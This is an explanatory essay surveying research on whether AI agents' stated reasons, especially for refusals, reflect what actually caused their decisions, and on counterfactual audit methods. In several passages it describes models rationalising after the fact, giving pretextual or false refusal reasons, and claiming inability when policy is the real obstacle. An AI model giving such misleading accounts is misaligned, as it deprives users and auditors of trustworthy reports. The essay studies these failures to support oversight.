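A stated reason can be true and have influenced the answer, yet still be incomplete. For example, an agent might refuse access to a file partly because the user is not authorised and partly because of the file's name, but state only the first reason. An auditor who treats that reason as complete will miss the influence of the file's name. Incomplete and unfaithful accounts differ mainly in how they can be remedied. Asking the agent again, or for more detail, can fill a gap, but it won't help if the agent cannot report the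 influence at all.

### Explanations as predictions

A good explanation of one decision should help people predict the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this idea, partly because older tests depend on models following misleading hints or making errors, which better models do less often.

They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two details. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

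(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains of 4 to 11 percentage points and scores of 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, a self-driving car could carry straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. If a stated reason commits the speaker in later cases, as Schauer argued, the second choice was inconsistent with that commitment. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, where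 the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for predictions of diabetes.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison in which both people and models made the predictions, and also got positive results. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that a model acting as the predictor can reach its prediction without using the explanation. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, guards against mistaking the predictor's own knowledge for help from the explanation.

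Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected odd model behaviour, mostly from real conversations, and traced its causes by editing the prompt and asking again. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had led to the error, although they do not affect what the function does.

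When Karvonen's team ran the same search on reasoning models, they found many odd behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the chain of thought. This can be consistent with the findings of Mayne and colleagues, whose cases listed a few relevant facts and called for an ordinary judgment, while Karvonen's team deliberately selected behaviour that looked strange. The finding suggests that written reasoning may help least with strange decisions, which are the ones an auditor would most like explained.

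### What people know about their own reasons

People also give sincere explanations that leave out the cause. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation *confabulation*.

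Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories of why anyone would act that way, so an onlooker would give much the same explanation. Mayne and colleagues ran a comparable check on models by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better on average in every family, but only by 2 to 4 points on the study's scale. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 36% with its own explanations and 32% with another model's. So around nine tenths of the benefit came from information that an outside model could supply, and the rest is some evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack.

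An AI agent's stated reasons are easier to check than a person's because a company can rerun the agent's decision with one fact changed. Nisbett and Wilson could not run the same test on a shopper, since they had no way to wipe the shopper's memory before rearranging the stockings.

### Rationalization that training encourages

Many developers train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and receives rewards for the good ones. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trace post-hoc rationalization to the fact that this training rewards a correct final answer whether or not the answer depended on the written reasoning.

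*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) tracks this process in models that reasoned about requests using a written set of principles while reinforcement learning changed how they tended to behave. During training, their reasoning shifted from applying the principles to finding ways around them to justify complying with the user. The training did not reward or penalize the reasoning text itself. A company that rewarded its file agent for keeping staff happy might similarly end up with an agent that interprets the data policy loosely and justifies its interpretation well.

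The explanation a user sees can also differ from the model's earlier reasoning. In an example from *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a small model writes in its private reasoning that it is guessing, then gives the user an argument for option C. Such mismatches became more common when the researchers told models to skip their thinking or keep it short. If an agent is meant to give one brief reason, it is therefore better to shorten what it tells the user than to restrict its thinking.

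### Refusals that give the wrong reason

Most of these experiments use questions with right answers, and much less is known about refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals from a range of models by the reason given. The models appealed to ethics in about 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited a policy in 6% and cited a lack of ability in 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. These figures don't show why the models refused, and Mayne and colleagues found explanations least informative on ethical questions.

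When a developer forbids something that is also unethical, either reason could explain a model's refusal. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in separating censorship, where a model declines because a topic is politically sensitive, from other refusals. If a model declined for that reason but called the topic unsafe, its explanation would in effect be a pretext, whether or not anyone intended it.

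*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) comes closest to documenting a false stated reason. It describes a model that cited a lack of information on topics sensitive for its provider or its policies, although it did comparable analysis on other topics. This is a single exploratory case, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals made because the model doesn't know something with refusals made because the request is dangerous. The two types share most of their internal signature. The paper interprets this to mean that the model commits to refusing and then specifies the type of refusal. If the file agent works this way, it could be on course to refuse before it has settled on a reason. That would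 make a mistaken reason easier to understand, though it doesn't show that the reasons models give are usually mistaken.

Training a model to explain its refusals is hard when its decisions to refuse rarely change. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an attempt to teach a model to predict when a change in its instructions would make it refuse. The model's refusals were so stable that the training data contained almost no examples of this, and the model never learned to predict one. A company training a file agent would need many nearly identical requests that its agent treats differently.

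### How much weight a stated reason deserves

None of these studies compares the faithfulness of a model that gives one reason with that of a model that gives several, so they leave open whether demanding one decisive reason makes that reason more faithful. Arunkumar V compared ordinary explanations with ones that listed every rule, but measured whether they showed people a way out of a denial, not whether the listed rules had caused it. A longer list is more likely to include the real cause, but it may also include reasons that had no influence, and an auditor can't tell which are which by reading it.

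Barez and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on stated reasons, but they do not conclude from the evidence of unfaithfulness, as some people do, that these reasons deserve no weight. They want researchers to test a chain of thought before treating it as an explanation, and to keep using it for communication and monitoring. They object to current practice. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and about 22% relied on the text as an account of the model's internal reasoning. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

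Ignoring stated reasons would also mean losing the improvement in prediction that Mayne and colleagues measured. Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them helped it predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

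Arcuschin and colleagues suggest a sensible middle course, which is to use written reasoning more to discount bad answers than to certify good ones. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the note about Maya's complaint against the IT department influences the agent when it refuses her. If the agent's reasoning cites the note as a reason, the auditor has found a serious problem, but reasoning that doesn't cite it is only weak evidence that the note had no influence. Assume that the agent discloses such an influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with planted answers, and never reports one that isn't there. One explanation that doesn't cite the note then lowers the probability from 20% to 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%.

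Ten explanations that don't mention the note would lower it to about 1%, but only if the agent had an independent 25% chance of admitting the influence each time. The small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested almost never acknowledged a hidden label, however often they answered. If the note affects the agent in the same way, the auditor could read many explanations and learn almost nothing about its influence. The auditor would learn more by deleting the note from a copy of Maya's record and repeating her request.

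## How to test a justification that contains several sufficient reasons

Deleting the note from a copy of Maya's record would reveal its influence only if the agent had no other reason to refuse her. On Monday it had two others, so it would have refused with or without the note. Those two reasons are also hard to test, because if either were removed, the agent would still refuse her for the other.

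### Why removing one reason at a time fails

Suppose an auditor has a copy of the agent and can change the facts of Monday's request. Granting Maya authorisation removes A, swapping the file for one without personal data removes B, and naming a colleague as the recipient removes C. An agent that follows its rule, A ∨ (B ∧ C), would respond like this:

| Facts removed | What the agent does |
|---|---|
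| None | Refuses |
| A | Refuses |
| B | Refuses |
| C | Refuses |
| B and C | Refuses |
| A and B | Sends the file |
| A and C | Sends the file |
| A, B and C | Sends the file |

The agent sends the file if A is removed along with B or C. An auditor who removed only one fact at a time would see three refusals and wrongly conclude that none of the facts made a difference.

Researchers who study neural networks usually test for causes by changing part of a network and seeing whether the output changes. This follows an old philosophical idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test misses every cause of an overdetermined effect, because the effect would still have happened if any one of them were absent. Wambaugh's test for holdings has the same flaw, which is why it turned two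 sufficient grounds into dicta.

Removing facts in combination solves the problem but takes more work. With *k* reasons, each either present or removed, the case has 2ᵏ versions, including the original. An auditor needs one altered version to test a single reason, three for two reasons, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

### Dividing up responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each fact a *degree of responsibility* for an outcome, even when no single fact is necessary. The degree is 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the fewest other changes that would make the outcome depend on that fact. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1.

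In Monday's refusal, A becomes decisive once the auditor removes B, so *m* is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. B and C each become decisive once the auditor removes A, so each one's degree of responsibility is also 1/2.

An auditor can use this number to work out how many facts to change at once. Removing a fact with a degree of 1/2 has a visible effect only if the auditor also removes one other fact, and a fact with a degree of 1/5 requires removing four others. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it gives A and B the same score, even though A is a complete reason and B is only half of one.

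The *Shapley value*, from game theory, does distinguish them. If the facts are added one at a time, in every possible order, each fact's value is the share of orders in which adding it changes consent to refusal.

| Order of adding the facts | Fact that brings about the refusal |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A brings about the refusal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) includes an example with the same structure. A prisoner dies if one guard fires a gun that is already loaded, or if a second guard loads a gun and a third fires it. The guard with the loaded gun also gets 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each.

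Shapley values can help an auditor who has time to check only one fact. Confirming A is enough to justify the refusal, but an auditor who confirmed B would still have to check C. However, Maya can't tell from the values what to fix. Suppose the agent had a different rule and refused only when the requester was unauthorised and the file either held personal data or was going outside the company.

| Fact | Responsibility under A ∨ (B ∧ C) | Shapley value | Responsibility under A ∧ (B ∨ C) | Shapley value |
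|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Both rules give the same Shapley values, but under the second rule Maya would get the file as soon as she had approval. A's degree of responsibility reflects this difference by rising to 1.

Using these measures also requires deciding whether the order of the agent's checks should count. In a standard puzzle, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. By the same reasoning, if the agent's software stopped at the authorisation check, A would keep its 1/2 and B and C would drop to 0. Baier and colleagues disagree about cases like this, arguing that if two assassins shoot someone at the same time, we would hold both responsible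 whichever bullet arrived first. An auditor who wants to know what happened inside the software on Monday should take the order into account, but Maya can ignore it because she wants to know what will happen next time.

Both calculations assume that the agent follows its written rule. If the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent was reacting to the file's name instead, A's expected responsibility falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Chockler and Halpern average over uncertainty in a similar way to define *blame*, which depends on what the person who acted knew at the time.

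### Deleting or corrupting steps of reasoning

When a model reasons in prose instead of following a written rule, researchers often alter the prose. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it, and measure how much less confident the model becomes in the right answer. They measure confidence as the margin between the right answer and its closest rival, scaled so that they can compare models. Their score, called normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is the percentage of that margin that disappears:

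NLDD = (original margin − margin after the error) ÷ |original margin| × 100.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75%. A score near zero suggests that the model did not need the step, and a negative score means that the error made it more confident. On school mathematics problems, two of the three small models had average scores of about 96%, and the third, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 61%. On logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% correctly but had an average score of −52%, so its written reasoning seems to have hindered it.

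If a justification gives several sufficient reasons, the score would depend on the order in which the model wrote them. Suppose the file agent decides based only on what it has written.

| Order in the agent's reasoning | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| B, C, A | Near zero | High | High |

If A comes first, corrupting it and cutting off the rest leaves the agent with no reason to refuse. If A comes last, B and C still support the refusal. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough, and suggest replacing a step but keeping what follows. But with stacked reasons, that would bring back the original problem. Each reason would score near zero because the others would still be in the text.

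Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and keep the rest. They call the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer *necessity*, and the share that produce the answer when shown alone *sufficiency*. Their score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC), is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). A high score means most sentences were needed and few were enough alone.

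| What the reasoning contains | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two facts, each enough alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text that played no part in the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The linked pair gets a perfect score, and the stacked reasons get zero even if the model relied on every word of them. The last two rows are identical because the model can still see the original question during the test. If it ignored its reasoning, it gives the same answer whichever sentence the researchers show it. The test also excludes one-sentence explanations, so it can't compare one decisive reason with several.

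Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, including some since superseded. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini but only 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4. They call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative". They considered whether the model might instead have several sufficient lines of reasoning, and argued that it would need at least 1,000 of them. This is wrong, because two are enough to bring the figure down to zero, as the file agent shows. Their own inequality makes 1,000 the maximum, not the minimum.

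One of their results suggests that deleting one sentence at a time can greatly understate how much a model relies on its reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, so it needed the reasoning. But deleting any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was also asked to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. It wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Telling an agent to give its decisive reason may likewise change what it writes without changing what its decision depends on. The choice of case made a bigger difference. When a review contained one clear sign of the critic's opinion, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time, compared with 35% when the signs conflicted. An auditor will therefore learn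 more from requests where only one ground for refusal holds.

Testing sentences in combination would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, changed a number in GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems and had the model rewrite everything after it. Where the original answer had been right, the new one was still right 68% of the time. Gao points out that if a model uses the majority value among three copies of a number, changing one copy will have little effect. Shapley values would give each copy a third of the credit, but computation time grows exponentially with the number of items. One reader also objected that Shapley values treat every order as possible, whereas word order matters in a text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a method in which the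 number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Because this is too few runs to test every combination, the method relies on a simplified model of how the steps affect later text.

Piecing separate results together is also risky. Mueller describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them and ducks. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, Maya's lack of authorisation may determine what the agent writes, and what it writes may determine its answer, even though the answer does not depend on her authorisation. If she had been authorised, the agent would have written about personal data instead and still refused.

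### When the test changes what it measures

Altering a model's reasoning can also change how the model reaches its answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. To add 435 to 111, for example, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. When the researchers changed a digit in one step, such as turning 511 into 611, the next result changed to match 39% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from its reasoning into its answer, it failed to copy an altered sum about half the time.

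The researchers suspected that the model had detected the error and worked around it in the many cases where it seemed to ignore its reasoning. To test this, they controlled its *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text affects what the model is processing. For one of the addition steps, they replaced the model's attention patterns with ones recorded from sums without errors. The altered digit then carried through to the next result 73% of the time, compared with 21% when the model could adjust its attention. With patterns recorded from other sums with errors, the figure was 15%, so holding attention fixed was not enough to cause the increase.

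An obvious error introduced by the test can therefore make a step look unused even though the model normally relies on it. A commenter on Gao's post had similarly compared the model to a reader who spots a typo and carries on with the number they expected. The Brown study used simple sums, which a model can easily work out another way, so the effect may be weaker on harder problems.

An agent checking a request can also get its answer directly from the access list. If the auditor edits the agent's reasoning to state that Maya is authorised, but the list still shows that she isn't, the agent may notice the conflict and trust the list. The auditor should instead change the list and have the agent reason again from the start.

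### Backups inside the network

Researchers have also found backups among the components of neural networks. They first described them in 2022, in an early language model called GPT-2 small. When the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, three components play a large part in supplying the name "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other components compensate. Disabling all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. A 2023 study called this kind of compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads.

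Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup component can look exactly like a component that does nothing while the rest of the network is intact. Their method disables the main components first, then measures how much more each remaining component matters than before. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, while disabling one component at a time scored 0.60. An auditor testing a justification does the same thing by removing reason A before testing reason B.

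Researchers dispute whether these components are really backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models as they judged whether statements were true. They weakened the main signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how other parts of the network responded. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to how much it was weakened, and 52 of those had been counteracting the signal all along. When the signal weakens, these parts counteract it less, which looks as if a backup has taken over. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten components the researchers could test behaved this way.

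On both accounts, removing one component makes it look less important than it is. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, the compensating parts are not backup causes that would be sufficient on their own, so compensation alone does not show that a network's decision was overdetermined. A component is also not the same thing as a reason. Finding a part of GPT-2 that helps to supply the name "Mary" does not show whether the file agent has a second ground for refusing.

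### Whether refusal has one internal cause

If each reason for refusing had its own signal inside the model, an auditor might be able to use those signals to tell which reasons contributed to a refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages, describes how researchers' views of refusal have changed. In 2024, one group linked refusals to a single pattern in a model's internal activity. In 2025, another group found many such patterns, and a third found that recognising a harmful request is separate from refusing it.

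*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has its own pattern. Most pairs of patterns had a similarity score between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more like one another than like refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities, but the patterns had similar effects on the model's behaviour. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tested whether shared prompt templates could make its two types of refusal look alike inside a model. Across 213 matched sets of prompts, the two types were less alike than the control prompts were, which ruled out that explanation.

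The evidence suggests that different triggers feed into a partly shared process. An auditor who detects a general refusal signal therefore can't tell from that signal alone which trigger caused the refusal. The studies also compare different kinds of refusal, so they don't show whether two reasons for the same refusal would produce separate signals.

### A practical audit

For now, the most useful way to audit an agent is to change the facts of the case and observe what it does. The auditor should first predict the agent's behavior from its stated reasons. The table shows what the agent would do under the rule it states and under four others it might be following instead.

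| Rule the agent follows | Remove A | Remove B | Remove C | Remove A and B | Remove A and C | Remove B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B with C (as stated) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| A only | Sends | Refuses | Refuses | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| A or B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Sends | Refuses | Refuses |
| Any two of the three | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Sends | Sends | Sends |
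| The file's name | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Four of the five rules give the same results when the auditor removes one fact at a time. When the auditor also removes pairs of facts, all five rules give different results.

Each altered request should look like one the agent might really receive. For example, the auditor could replace the personal data with product data of about the same length and keep the file's name. The auditor should also run each version repeatedly, perhaps 20 times. If the agent refuses all 20 times, the auditor can be 95% confident that it refuses that version at least 86% of the time.

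The amount of testing needed depends on how many reasons the agent gives and how the auditor tests them. This table counts the altered versions needed when each reason is a single fact.

| Reasons given | Remove facts alone and in pairs | Keep each reason by itself, then remove them all | Try every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Five | 15 | 6 | 31 |

If an agent gives five reasons and claims that each is sufficient, the auditor should keep one reason and remove the other four, repeat this for each reason, and finally remove all five. If the agent refuses in the first five versions and consents in the last, its claim holds, as long as an extra fault never turns a refusal into consent. Removing only one or two reasons at a time cannot confirm the claim, because at least three reasons remain in each of the 15 versions. An agent with five sufficient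 reasons would refuse every time, but so would an agent that was reacting to the file's name. If one reason turns out not to be sufficient alone, the auditor can pair it with each of the others to see whether it is half of a linked reason.

With 20 runs of the original request and of each altered version, the test takes 40 runs for one reason, 80 for two and 140 for five. The runs can be cheap. Basu and Chakraborty paid $1–2 to test a model on a task, usually with several hundred short examples and about 15 runs of each. A long file would cost more to process, but the larger expense is probably preparing realistic versions of the request.

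A justification with one reason takes the fewest tests to check, but only if the agent had no other reason. Suppose the agent cites only Maya's lack of authorisation, and the company's records contain 20 facts about her request. If the auditor changes the request so that Maya is authorised and the agent still refuses, any of the other 19 facts could be responsible, alone or in combination. The 20 facts form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total. If the agent had also cited the personal data and the outside recipient, the auditor could have tested every combination of the three facts with seven altered versions of the request.

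The same method can reveal a reason that the agent left out, such as the note about Maya's complaint. The auditor should start with a version in which Maya is authorised and the file contains no personal data, then run it with and without the note. If the agent sends the file in all 20 runs without the note but in only 12 of 20 with it, the note is affecting its decisions.

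## How people respond to more reasons

A longer answer can change how much Maya likes the agent, how far she trusts it, and how well she can tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one. These don't always change together. She might, for example, like an answer that misleads her. Most experiments measure liking or trust, and most compare an explanation with no explanation rather than several reasons with one.

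### What people like in a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each rate eight chatbot answers. Participants received a question to ask and a harmless or malicious motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group. The chatbot either answered in full or held back in one of four ways.

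| Response | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and adds nothing |
| Explained refusal | Declines and says why |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is refusing |

People liked full answers best, even when they had been assigned a malicious motive. Direct refusals did worst, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Explained refusals did somewhat better, mainly because people found them more transparent. Partial compliance did best of the four kinds of refusal, lowering people's positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusals did.

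People liked a refusal more when it came with an explanation, but the refusal they liked most gave no reason and hid that it was a refusal. If the file agent treated Maya this way, it might send her a general description of what customer files contain. She might be happier on Monday, but she wouldn't know that she needed approval. The experiment varied whether the chatbot explained itself, not how many reasons it gave, and it didn't test whether people could spot an unjustified refusal. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stuck to it.

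Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how people judged answers to their own prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch used a trained classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 of these comparisons. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite missing information or ability.

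| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons overall. Users tolerated ethical refusals more when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as harmful, but those refusals still won only 11% of their comparisons.

Longer ethical refusals also tended to win more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate about 9 percentage points higher, a large difference given the 8% average. Length had no clear effect for technical refusals. Both kinds did slightly better when their wording was closer to the user's prompt. But Pasch measured length in characters, so a longer refusal may contain an alternative suggestion or a politer tone rather than a second reason. The data are also observational, so they can't show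 that the extra length caused the higher win rate.

People respond differently to ethical and technical refusals, which creates an incentive to give a false reason. "I can't open that file" would probably annoy Maya less than "you aren't allowed to have it". If a company judged its agent by staff satisfaction, the agent might learn to say it couldn't open the file when the policy was the real obstacle. Maya would then report a fault to IT instead of asking for approval.

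### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both whether people reached the right answer and what they thought of the model's response. Each of 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They could see a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

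| What came with the model's answer | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong | Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 3.9 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 5.4 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When there were no sources, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at about 5.5 out of 7, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether an explanation helped them judge the answer.

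Explanations helped more when the model was right than they hurt when it was wrong. With these figures, they would raise overall accuracy for any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. The threshold would differ for other questions, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that most people get wrong unaided. For an auditor looking for mistaken refusals, an explanation that makes mistakes harder to notice is a problem even if it improves overall accuracy.

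Sources helped people both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit, lowering the share of people who were right from 32% to 23%.

Of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One supported a yes answer to the question about Brazil but put the country's population at 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is less than half. People were right 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time when it didn't. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

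This suggests that a second reason could improve judgement by exposing a contradiction. If the file agent gave reasons that can't all be true (kettle logic), Maya could see that something was wrong without checking any of them. A single reason gives her less chance to find a contradiction. But about 70% of participants still accepted the answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so an operator shouldn't rely on readers to notice.

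An earlier experiment found that people judge explanations differently when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When participants rated responses one at a time, the type of explanation did not significantly affect their trust, and they trusted even responses with deliberately false explanations. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with explanations above one that only claimed the model had thought carefully, and they ranked false explanations lower.

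Maya sees one reply at a time, so she is in the position where people noticed least. The company could avoid this for an auditor by showing the agent's explanations of two similar requests side by side, which would also make it easier to see whether the agent had applied the same reason to both.

### One citation or five

Kim and Sharma's teams varied whether an explanation was present and what it was like, but not how many reasons it contained. Ding, Facciani and colleagues came closer in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* by varying the number of citations. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken from other people's questions.

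Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one. They trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. Few participants would have discovered that the links were irrelevant, because they checked citations, by holding the mouse over a link to see its address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). When they did check irrelevant citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, although this comparison is based on a small number of answers.

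Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign that a person already had doubts, so this result doesn't show that citations lose their value when people look at them. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one. The extra citations may have invited checking, or people may have moved the mouse over a link by accident more often because there were more links.

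Citations differ somewhat from reasons, because five websites that give the distance to the moon all support one claim, whereas the file agent's two grounds support its refusal separately. Still, if readers respond to reasons as they did to citations, the agent would gain most of the trust it could gain from its first reason, true or not, and little from the next four. None of these experiments gave people the same refusal with one, two and five sufficient reasons and then tested whether they could tell when the refusal was wrong.

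### Counting reasons and weighing them

In an experiment published in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave people human-written arguments for introducing a graduation exam, either the following year or ten years later. The Japanese summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number") reports that people who thought the exam was ten years away responded to the number of arguments, not their quality. People who expected it the following year responded to quality instead.

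Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, add that the longer version had nine arguments and the shorter one three. They attribute the preference for nine to a rule of thumb that longer messages are stronger. Petty and Cacioppo, in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, fit this into a broader theory in which people want correct opinions but can't examine every message closely. When people have little motivation or ability to do so, they rely on cues such as an expert source or the number of arguments.

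In the 1984 experiment, involved readers became more favourable when given more strong arguments and less favourable when given more weak ones.

An earlier experiment fits less neatly. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable writer. Six arguments persuaded involved readers more than two did, which matches the 1984 result if the arguments were good. But the number made no difference to uninvolved readers, who were swayed by how likable the writer was, so we can't assume that more arguments will always persuade inattentive readers. Perhaps people who aren't reading closely use whichever cue stands out, and a likable writer stood out more than four extra arguments.

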